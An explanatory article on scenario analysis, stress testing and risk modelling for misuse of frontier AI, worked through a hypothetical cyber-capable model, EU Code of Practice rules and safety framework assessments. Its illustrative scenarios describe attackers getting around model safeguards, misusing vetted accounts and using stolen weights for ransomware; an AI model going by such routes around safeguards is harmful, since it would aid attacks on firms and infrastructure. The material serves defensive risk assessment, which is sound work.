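# Scenario analysis and stress testing of frontier AI capability and misuse risks

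## What scenario-based evaluation is and why capability tests are not enough

Scenario-based evaluation is a way of judging how much harm a technology could do. Analysts describe specific sequences of events, each leading from a cause to a loss, and work out the consequences of each. Military planners, nuclear engineers and bank supervisors have used versions of it for decades. A newer use is evaluating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that can help a bank's security team find a flaw in its software can also help a thief find it.

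Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use an AI model to cause harm. Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The developer can release the model to everyone, release it in stages starting with a vetted group, or hold it back for now. Test results alone are not enough to decide which.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program can grade. For hacking, the tasks are typically practice systems with a known flaw, and the score is the share the model breaks into. Experts can also attack a realistic network with the model's help, or researchers can compare a group of people given the model with a group without it.

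Comparing two groups comes closest to answering the question that matters, but it is the hardest evaluation to run. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by the analyst Holden Karnofsky, describes an ideal version for chemical and biological weapons. Researchers would give reasonably talented people without expertise some money, some time and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and see whether they did better than a control group. Because nobody can run that experiment, testers use harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps or, more often at the time of the primer, simple question sets. Only a poor score on a question set supports a firm conclusion. A model that cannot answer chemistry questions is unlikely to replace a human chemist as an adviser, but a model that answers them all may still be useless to someone whose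 experiment has failed for an undocumented reason.

Test scores can also be a poor measure of capability itself. A model may fail a test that it might pass with better prompts, further training or more tools, or it may pass because it memorised similar tasks from its training data.

Cyber tests have all these problems and some others. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which compares the main cyber benchmarks, notes that they differ in the kind of task, the software around the model and the definition of success, so scores from different benchmarks cannot be compared directly. One evaluation it describes ran without the filters that screen requests in the public product, and with network access limited to an internal software cache. Removing the filters may make the model look more dangerous than the product is, although limiting network access may have the opposite effect. *LLM Cyber Evaluations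 Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticised the many research papers that treat a completed hacking task as direct evidence of risk, and proposed adding operational factors and an analysis of impact.

### From capability to harm

A capability leads to a loss only if several other things happen. Someone who wants to attack must have access to the model in a form whose safeguards they can get around. Each step of their attack must succeed, and the target's defences must fail. The loss may then be trivial or enormous, depending on who the target is.

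*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple cyber case in which moderately resourced criminal groups attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI helps the groups collect email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. Each step then takes less time and expertise, so the groups attack more often and succeed more often.

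A rough calculation shows how far the loss can move while the model stays the same:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

The middle term is the product of the chances of success at each stage of an attempt. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of getting into a firm's network, then a 30% chance of spreading through it, then a 50% chance of getting past the remaining defences. The chance of all three is 1.5%. All the figures in the table are invented for illustration, and the model's benchmark score is the same in every row.

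| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Successes per year | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release; criminals attack small firms | 10,000 | 1.5% | 150 | $200,000 | $30 million |
| Staged release; few criminals get access | 250 | 1.5% | 3.75 | $200,000 | $750,000 |
| Wide release; the firms have fixed their software and keep tested backups | 10,000 | 0.06% | 6 | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
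| Wide release; two skilled groups attack power suppliers | 10 | 0.15% | 0.015 | $2 billion | $30 million |

Staged release cuts the loss in the first row by a factor of forty, and better backups and repairs do nearly as well without any change to the release. The first and last rows have the same average loss, but in the first, small firms lose money every week, while in the last, the only loss comes from a blackout about once in 67 years. This is why *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls capabilities sources of risk and treats a capability score as an input to a risk model, which is a quantitative description of how a scenario leads to harm. The model's output has to be in units of harm and likelihood.

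Some of the $30 million loss in the first row would have occurred without AI. Baseline risk is the estimated risk if attackers had no useful help from AI. Suppose that, without this help, the same criminals would make 4,000 attempts a year and succeed in 1% of them, for 40 successful attacks and a loss of $8 million. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, volume or reach that comes from using AI. Here, AI lets the criminals make two and a half times as many attempts and makes each attempt one and a half times as likely to succeed, which raises the yearly loss by $22 million.

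Developers do not agree on which baseline to subtract. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. A developer that always compares a new model with its last one can report a modest increase every time while the total risk keeps growing. If five releases each raise the risk by 20%, it ends up about two and a half times as high as it was at the start.

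### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Most frontier developers use if-then commitments rather than calculating anything like the table. Under such a commitment, if a test shows that a model has a certain capability, the developer delays release or further development until certain safeguards are in place.

In the Carnegie primer's example, the "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

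Critics object that none of this measures risk. The 10% in the example is the chance of success for a person who tries, and the commitment contains no estimate of how many people would try or how much the safeguards reduce the harm. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often leave out the threat landscape, which makes safeguards hard to justify or calibrate. They compare the practice with that of older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A developer with only a capability threshold cannot assess whether a second filter would bring an unacceptable risk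 down to a broadly acceptable level, as a nuclear engineer can for a second pump.

Defenders reply that a developer can act on a capability threshold before anyone can measure the risk, and that people who disagree about the risk can adopt the same threshold. Those who expect the dangerous capability soon get safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect to pay for little more than some testing. Developers can also allow for poor measurement by requiring safeguards once a model is near the capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues more broadly that risk management should develop the way AI products do, through early release and iteration. His primer lists as open questions how big the risks are and how anyone would determine that safeguards are sufficient.

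The reply is a convincing defence of having thresholds, because waiting for a reliable estimate could mean waiting until after the harm. It is much less helpful to the developer with the cyber model, who already knows that the model has crossed the threshold and has to choose between wide and staged release. That choice depends on how many attackers the vetting would keep out and what defenders would do with the extra months, and a threshold accounts for neither. A developer can keep the threshold as an alarm and still need an estimate of harm, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now also calls for.

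### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How good such an estimate can be depends on the kind of uncertainty the developer faces. In the easiest case, the probabilities are known. For example, a company that has sent its staff thousands of fake phishing emails (which try to trick people into giving up a password) can count how many people clicked, and next month's rate will probably be similar.

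In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a harder case, in which people can list the events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Criminals using an AI model to shut down a city's water supply is one such event, because there is no record from which to count how often it happens.

Deep uncertainty goes further. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

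- the model of how the main forces relate to one another;
- the probability distributions for the key variables;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

They were writing about policy over many decades, but they present the long term as just one example of deep uncertainty. The cyber release fits all three parts of the definition, even though its horizon is only months. Attackers and defenders will both use the model to find flaws, and specialists can reasonably disagree about which side gains more. Nobody has a probability distribution for how many groups would switch to the new model. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about how many small frauds are as bad as one hospital going without computers for a day.

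Consulting more experts does not reliably close such gaps. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, describes a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and highly accurate amateur forecasters about risks to human survival. The two groups debated for months, with incentives to persuade each other, but did not converge on AI. The tournament concerned extinction, which is a much more remote question than ransomware next year, so it does not prove that cyber specialists would stay as far apart. Lempert and colleagues add that self-interest can also cause disagreement, because parties with a stake in a decision tend to choose the probabilities that support the policy they already want.

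All of this assumes that somebody has thought of the event. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that with frontier AI even the list of events is incomplete. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. They contrast this with medicine, where a doctor may not know how likely a new drug is to damage the liver but does know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and how much harm it does. An event that nobody has imagined has no such description, so analysts cannot give it a probability and in effect count its risk as zero. Finding more of these events is a practical problem for anyone building a set of scenarios.

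### Scenarios and stress tests

A scenario describes a course of events from a cause through intermediate steps to a harm, and is used for analysis, not as a prediction. Touzet and colleagues say a scenario should include the initial hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may hold or fail, and the final harm. One of their examples begins with the public release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can create convincing phishing schemes. The scenario branches on whether attackers adapt the model, then on whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they do not, on whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

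Scenarios can be very specific. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce one from the American government's terrorism insurance programme, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the hour and the wind direction. Insurers must estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, with no past claims of that kind to consult. The location and wind direction let them look up which customers have buildings downwind.

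Scenario analysis means working out the consequences of several scenarios and comparing them. It uses several because any single story about the future is almost certain to be wrong, and a plan that fits one story closely may fail in any other. The developer in the cyber example would ask how wide release, staged release and delay each turn out if defenders repair their software quickly, if they repair it slowly, and if someone steals the model. If one option works acceptably in all three cases, people don't have to agree on which case is most likely. If none does, the disagreement at least narrows to a question that forecasters can work on, such as how fast small firms install repairs.

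A stress test imposes a severe but plausible scenario on an organisation or system and measures how it copes. For example, a developer might have its own specialists act as attackers who have bypassed the safeguards and are using a thousand accounts at once, then time how long the monitoring team takes to notice and shut them out. This tests the organisation and its defences, which no benchmark score covers.

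These methods come from several fields. In the 1950s, analysts at RAND, an American research institute, wrote scenarios of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Companies took up the practice, and Lempert and colleagues credit it with Shell's nimble response when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, because its managers had already thought through such a fall. Much of the arithmetic comes from nuclear engineers, who used fault trees to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees to follow an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes. Bank supervisors made stress tests routine after the 2008 financial crisis, calculating whether a bank's capital would survive a deep recession. These tools must be adapted for misuse because attackers, unlike equipment, learn from the defences they face. Touzet and colleagues point out that a phishing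 attacker learns from the first hundred failures before making the next attempt, so a calculation that treats every attempt as independent, with the same chance of success, will underestimate the risk of an eventual break-in.

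## Choosing the decision, the time horizon and the type of exercise

Before anyone writes a scenario, the developer with the cyber model should write down who will decide what, by when, and which results would change the decision. Ziosi and colleagues treat this kind of planning as the first stage of risk management, because it determines which harms the analysts look at, whom they consult and how much risk they will accept. They also found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

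### The decision statement

For the cyber model, the statement might look like this. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive. The chief risk officer, who has no responsibility for research or products, can refer the decision to the board's risk committee. |
| The options | Wide release: anyone can use the model online, behind filters. Staged release: 200 vetted security firms and software maintainers get it four months before everyone else. Not yet: nobody outside the company gets it for at least three months. |
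| By when | 1 March, six weeks away. |
| Starting position | Staged release, which also applies if the analysis is late or inconclusive. |
| Results that would change it | Wide release, if it would add less than $5 million to ransomware losses over the next year even with small firms slow to repair their software. Not yet, if company specialists posing as attackers can misuse a vetted account for a week before the monitoring team notices. |

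The last row is the hardest to write. The $5 million is what staged release would cost over the year in lost revenue and in delayed fixes by defenders without early access. If wide release would add less than that to crime victims' losses, staged release costs more than it saves. This comparison counts a dollar of the company's revenue the same as a dollar stolen from a small firm. Not everyone would accept that, and the chief executive should have to defend it before the results come in.

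The next step is to check whether the analysis could change the decision. Suppose staged release would cost $5 million either way, while wide release would cost $22 million if small firms repair their software slowly and $1 million if they repair it quickly. If the two cases are equally likely, wide release costs $11.5 million on average, so without further study the company would choose staged release. A study that revealed the repair speed in advance would let the company choose wide release in the fast case and staged release in the slow one. This would reduce the average cost to $3 million, so the study is worth up to $2 million.

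If staged release costs only $500,000, it is the cheapest option in both cases, so a study of repair speed is worth nothing to this decision. This holds whatever the odds are, whereas the $2 million figure depended on even odds, which nobody can really know.

### How far ahead to look

The time horizon is the period over which the analysts count harm, and it determines what they can treat as constant. Over six weeks, they can hold nearly everything fixed, including the model, its filters and the number of criminals who know how to use it. Over a year, competitors release similar models, criminals build tools around them and firms repair some of their software. Over three years, the analysts cannot assume that the model will still be in use.

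The error grows quickly with the time horizon. The earlier example of wide release assumed 10,000 attempted attacks a year, or about 833 a month. If the monthly number starts there but grows by 10% each month, there will be about 2,760 attempts in the first three months instead of 2,500, and about 17,800 in the first year instead of 10,000. Over two years there will be about 74,000 instead of 20,000, so an estimate that assumes a constant rate will be too low to be useful.

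A short horizon can understate both the harms and the benefits of wide release. If criminals need three months to build tools around the model, a three-month horizon will capture the early benefits and almost none of the harm. It can also leave out later benefits, because a flaw that a defender fixes this spring stays fixed for years.

A better rule is to look ahead for at least as long as the company is committed to its choice. A developer can close a vetted account within minutes, so the first analysis of staged release mainly has to cover the period until the next review. If the developer lets people download the model's weights, it can never get them back, so the analysis has to cover years in which attackers can work on removing the safeguards. For the cyber model, a year is a reasonable compromise, with a review when the four months of vetted access end.

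### Four types of exercise

The table compares four types of exercise. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scripted emergency that they would handle if it were real. The costs are rough guesses for one developer assessing one model.

| Exercise | Question it answers | Inputs | Output | Time and people | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory scenario analysis | What could happen, and where would each option fail? | Threat reports, past incidents, specialists from several fields | Several scenarios, with the result of each option in each | 3–6 people for 2–6 weeks | Taking the most vivid story for the most likely one |
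| Stress test | Do the safeguards and staff cope with one severe attack? | A detailed scenario, the real safeguards, skilled people to play the attackers | Measurements, such as hours until detection | 5–15 people for 3–8 weeks | Taking a pass as protection against attacks that nobody tried |
| Probabilistic risk model | How likely is the harm, and how large? | Test scores, attack data, expert estimates for each step | A range of losses for each option, with probabilities | 3–8 people and a panel of experts for 2–6 months | Trusting precise results that rest on guesses |
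| Tabletop exercise | Do people know who does what in an emergency? | A script, a facilitator, the people who would respond | A list of gaps in the plan | 10–20 people for a day, after 2–4 weeks of preparation | Taking agreement in a meeting room as evidence that the plan works |

The decision statement already points to two types of exercise. Its condition for wide release is an amount of money, which only a risk model can estimate, and its condition for holding the model back is a detection time, which a stress test can measure. A full risk model would take longer than the six weeks available, so the developer could spend the first week on exploratory scenarios, then model only the ransomware scenario while a second team runs the stress test. The tabletop exercise can take place between 1 March and the release, because by then staff need to know who may shut down access in the middle of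 the night.

If specialists cannot agree on how attackers would use the model, putting probabilities on each step of an attack will mostly hide the disagreement. Exploratory scenarios are more useful in that case, even though they produce no single estimate.

### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. Companies can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

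The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. Companies that sign up, known as signatories, must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. For the cyber model, the assessment would go as follows:

1. The developer writes scenarios for each risk. The Code sets no minimum number or level of detail beyond "appropriate".
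2. It models the risk, which means working out the pathways from the model to the harm. It must build on the scenarios and use methods that are at least state of the art.
3. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a numerical range, a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single word such as "moderate".
4. It determines whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with a set of risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer also adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves or attackers get around the safeguards.

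A signatory to the Code may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code lists access for vetted users as one possible safeguard, so a developer could use staged release to reduce an unacceptable risk, provided it can justify its claim that the risk is now acceptable.

The scenarios also affect how skilled the testers need to be, because testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. A scenario about a skilled criminal group therefore requires more skilled testers than one about a novice. The Code describes 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, which would take four of the developer's six weeks.

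Before releasing a model, the signatory writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risk is acceptable, how the company decided to proceed and which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The report contains much of the same information as a decision statement, but a company can write it after deciding.

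The weak point is the link between the estimate and the decision, because risk tiers may include risk estimates but do not have to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template whose "unacceptable" tier for cyber offence describes a model that can carry out attacks autonomously at a certain level of sophistication. The tier does not specify a number of attackers or an amount of damage. A developer could rate its cyber risk "moderate" and compare the model with such a tier without calculating a loss. It would still have to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and the AI Office could press for a better estimate when reviewing that justification.

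The Code is more specific about responsibilities. A company can satisfy this part by having a board committee oversee the risks and making senior executives in research or products responsible for managing them. A different executive, who must not also run research or products, monitors the work, and someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks whether the process is adequate. These roles do not determine who makes the final release decision, so the company has to specify that itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies the division of responsibilities as the part of this commitment that most needs clarification and provides a checklist for it.

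#### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office uses these powers to enforce the Act, not the Code, so a company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet its legal duties under the Act.

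The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Such requests are a preliminary step and do not establish that anyone broke the law. In October, the Commission was still reviewing replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

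The AI Office has also begun to restrict marginal-risk clauses, which some frameworks include to let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model without them. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office will accept these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. The office has also hired a group led by the consulting company Capgemini to model cyber threats and develop evaluation tools, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. It could eventually compare developers' own estimates with the results of that work.

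### What developers have written down

Most of the public evidence about developers' plans comes from their frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores.

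Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

Every company scored between 0% and 10% on identifying unknown risks. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA mentioned tests that might turn up something new, but no company committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside their own models, such as attackers becoming more skilled. A company that does not track such changes cannot know when its assumptions about attackers no longer hold, even if it chose its time horizon carefully.

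Stelling and colleagues describe xAI's framework as the only one with published risk models. It sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. But they scored Meta higher on risk modelling, at 41% against xAI's 31%, because Meta committed to mapping causal pathways and published threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome. In one scenario, an automated attack breaks into a fully updated corporate network and steals its secrets or holds them to ransom. None of the twelve companies attached a probability or a severity score to its risk models, so none published the kind of quantitative model that the decision about the cyber model requires.

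The frameworks were also imprecise about how much risk is too much. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not specify what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. No company set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto a release.

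These scores measure documents and may not reflect what the companies do. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended searches for harmful behaviour in a 2022 research paper, but the assessment covered only frameworks. Companies can also do less than they commit to. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Even with these caveats, the missing probabilities matter, because outsiders would need them to check a company's risk tolerance.

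Some of the documents have since changed. The assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic published version 3 in February 2026. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has explained how its practices fit the Code, but the Code does not require developers to publish a risk model. Signatories send their modelling results to the AI Office and only have to publish summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Developers could therefore improve their risk analysis considerably without outsiders being able to tell.

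### When no decision depends on the result

Suppose the developer of the cyber model had skipped the decision statement and asked a team to "assess the cyber risk". Three months later, the team delivers twelve scenarios and concludes that the risk is moderate but highly uncertain. The head of products reads "moderate" as permission to release, while the head of security reads "highly uncertain" as a reason to wait. The model is already public, because its release date of 1 March has passed. Nobody had to overrule the analysis to release it, because the developer had not specified which results would count against release.

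Even a clear threshold is little use if the company can drop it after seeing the test results. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August 2025, omitted them. xAI may have had good reasons for the change, but outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting the thresholds or backing away from them. If a company records its threshold before testing and explains any later change, as the Code requires for changes to a framework, others can at least judge its reasons.

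Searches for unknown risks are hard to tie to a release decision, because nobody can say in advance which result would stop a release. A company that funds only exercises with a predefined threshold will therefore never look for unknown risks. These searches can still inform smaller decisions. Each quarter, for instance, the chief risk officer could choose which newly imagined scenarios deserve a risk model, which need only monitoring and which to drop.

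## Building a set of scenarios

The developer of the cyber model has one week to write exploratory scenarios, enough for perhaps ten, but there are hundreds of possible combinations of attacker, target and method. The usual procedure is to list the dimensions on which attacks differ, combine them into a grid, discard most of the combinations by stated rules and write each remaining one as a causal story. The rules need the closest checking, because any attack discarded at this step is missing from every later calculation.

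### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published by SaferAI in December 2025, gives a worked example. Murray, Quarks and colleagues chose three dimensions for their scenarios: the attacker, the target and the type of attack. They considered adding the target's defences and the attacker's intent but left them out, reasoning that the first three dimensions already determine both. They measured all harm in dollars for consistency, while acknowledging that an attack on infrastructure can kill people.

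They filled in the dimensions from existing lists where they could, so that others could repeat the work. For attackers, they used a five-level scale from RAND, which runs from hobbyists at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. For targets, they took the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure and sorted the sectors into four groups:

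- financially attractive or data-rich targets, such as banks and hospitals;
- targets of interest to foreign states, such as defence companies;
- facilities that run on industrial control systems, such as power and water plants;
- transport and emergency services.

They had more trouble with the types of attack. They started with seven categories from a study of real attempts to use AI in attacks, but a category such as phishing describes only one step of an attack. They instead wrote descriptions of whole attacks, with help from cybersecurity experts.

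A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), puts the number of possible combinations at 560. Multiplying five levels of attacker by the sixteen sectors on the American list and seven types of attack gives the same number. Sorting the sectors into four groups reduces the total to 140 before any combinations are discarded.

The cyber study then applied four filters, which left nine scenarios. The researchers favoured attacks that historical data show to be common, such as ransomware against companies. They removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers noticeable help, and removed near-duplicates.

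| | Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Financially attractive or data-rich | Deceptive messages, including fake business emails |
| 2 | Level 2 | Financially attractive or data-rich | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data and demanding money |
| 3 | Level 2 | Financially attractive or data-rich | Stealing passwords in order to sell access to other criminals |
| 4 | Level 3 | Financially attractive or data-rich | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
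| 5 | Level 3 | Small firms | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen data |
| 6 | Level 3 | Large firms | The same as 5 |
| 7 | Level 4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage, starting from the office network |
| 8 | Level 4 | Large infrastructure facility | The same as 7 |
| 9 | Level 5 | Defence, government and communications | Espionage with malware that changes its form |

Scenarios 5 and 6 differ only in the size of the target, as do 7 and 8. The researchers paired them to find out whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended targets than before.

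### What the filters remove

The table omits the fourth group of targets, transport and emergency services. It includes espionage by the most capable states but not sabotage. Hospitals share a group with banks, so a ransomware attack that closes an emergency department counts as an expensive attack on a business. There may be good reasons for each of these omissions, but outsiders can identify the omissions only because the study published its lists and filters.

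Historical prevalence is the riskiest filter because AI can change which attacks are common. An attack that is rare because it takes an expert a month may become common once it takes an hour, but a filter based on past frequency would exclude it. The companion paper partly corrects for this by including some novel elements and a question about which attacks AI might make possible for the first time. However, it applies that question only after filtering the list by historical prevalence and plausibility.

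If analysts keep only the scenarios in which they expect AI to help attackers, they cannot use the share in which it does help as evidence of how often AI helps attackers in general.

The biggest problem for the release decision is that Murray and colleagues assume attackers have full use of the model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by using a modified version of a downloadable model. Under that assumption, wide release and staged release look identical. The developer therefore has to add a fourth dimension, the attackers' route to the model: an ordinary account behind filters, a misused vetted account or stolen weights. Nine scenarios and three routes give 27 combinations to filter. A hobbyist with stolen weights is a realistic combination, because a hobbyist can download weights that somebody else stole and published.

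The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started its scenarios of advanced AI with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. Its team ruled out combinations containing pairs or triplets of answers that did not belong together, then grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. This saves a lot of time because a rule about two answers removes 128 combinations at once and a rule about three removes 64, but it also means that a single bad rule can remove a large part of the set.

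One of the team's rules discards every future that combines a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international safety agreement. A clear front-runner is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow lead means the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The first two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American. But a Chinese developer with a year's lead would meet both definitions, so the rule also removes a future that could happen.

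The team also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, because it considered them less relevant to policy, not because it considered them unlikely. That makes sense for a set of warnings, but a developer using the same scenarios to decide whether to publish a model's weights would see only futures in which publication went badly. Teams can avoid this by recording whether they discarded each combination as impossible, implausible or uninteresting, and restoring the uninteresting ones when the scenarios are used for a different decision.

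### Turning a combination into a causal story

A row such as "level 3 attacker, small firms, ransomware" leaves most details of the attack unspecified, including details about the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to record these before they test a model, so that they cannot decide after a worrying result that they had a weaker attacker in mind.

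The next choice is which steps to include. Murray and colleagues worked from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 kinds of step. They included a step only if failing at it would end the attack. They sometimes treated preparation as certain to succeed, because a group that fails to prepare never launches an attack. That failure already lowers the number of attempts, so lowering the chance of success as well would count it twice.

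For the cyber model under staged release, scenario 5 might become the following story, with invented details:

1. A ransomware group of five people, with $50,000 and two months to spend, buys an employee's login from a vetted security firm.
2. The group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in backup software that many small firms use. The developer's monitoring team does not notice.
3. The group breaks into several hundred firms before the software's maker can issue a repair.
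4. It copies the firms' files, locks the originals and demands payment.
5. Firms without a separate backup pay or lose weeks of business.

Somebody could stop the attack at almost every step. The developer could require a second login check, another vetted user might find the flaw first, and the firms could keep offline backups. Carpenter and colleagues require that a scenario used to plan countermeasures include at least one event at which a different action would have prevented the loss.

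Splitting a scenario into finer steps makes each step easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with a test of the model. However, Murray and colleagues warn that each split restricts the scenario to particular routes. Two experts estimating neighbouring steps may also picture different routes, so that their combined estimate doesn't correspond to any possible attack. The researchers stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step, and usually leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds.

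### Working forwards and backwards

A team can write the same scenario forwards from a capability or backwards from a harm. Working forwards, it starts with a capability, such as finding software flaws faster than firms repair them, and asks who would use it, against whom and with what result. This suits a release decision because the developer would be releasing that capability. But it misses any harm that depends on a capability nobody tested, and it can miss harms that need several modest capabilities together. A model that is only fairly good at finding flaws and writing deceptive messages may still help someone who needs both. The number of possible paths also grows quickly. Ten events with two outcomes each make 1,024 paths, and a team in a hurry will tend to keep the familiar ones.

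Working backwards, the team begins with a harm, such as a city without running water for two days, and asks what would have to happen first. Murray and colleagues use this method to break down an attack's chance of success. It also reveals causes unrelated to AI, such as a bribed employee, and the team needs these causes for the baseline. But the method cannot find a harm that nobody thought to start from, and the team tends to stop at causes it already knows.

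Comparing the results of the backward and forward analyses is often more useful than either result alone. If the backward analysis includes a step that no test covers, the developer needs another test. If the forward analysis finds a capability that leads to none of the listed harms, either the capability is harmless or the list is incomplete.

### Estimating losses from events that have not happened

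Both methods need somebody to think of a starting point. Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine, which they call dark speculation, for imagining catastrophes before they happen. They divide possible catastrophes into unimagined, imagined and observed, and count one as imagined once somebody has described it in enough detail for others to estimate its losses. In their routine, one group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, another estimates its probability and losses, and the two groups then repeat the process with a new story.

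They describe the losses with a formula from insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events up to time t, Z₁ is the loss from the first event, Z₂ the loss from the second, and so on. If two attacks in the first year cost $150,000 and $400,000, then X(1) is $550,000. In the simplest version, events occur independently at a constant average rate, and the size of each loss does not depend on the others. The expected yearly loss is then the average number of events per year times the average loss per event.

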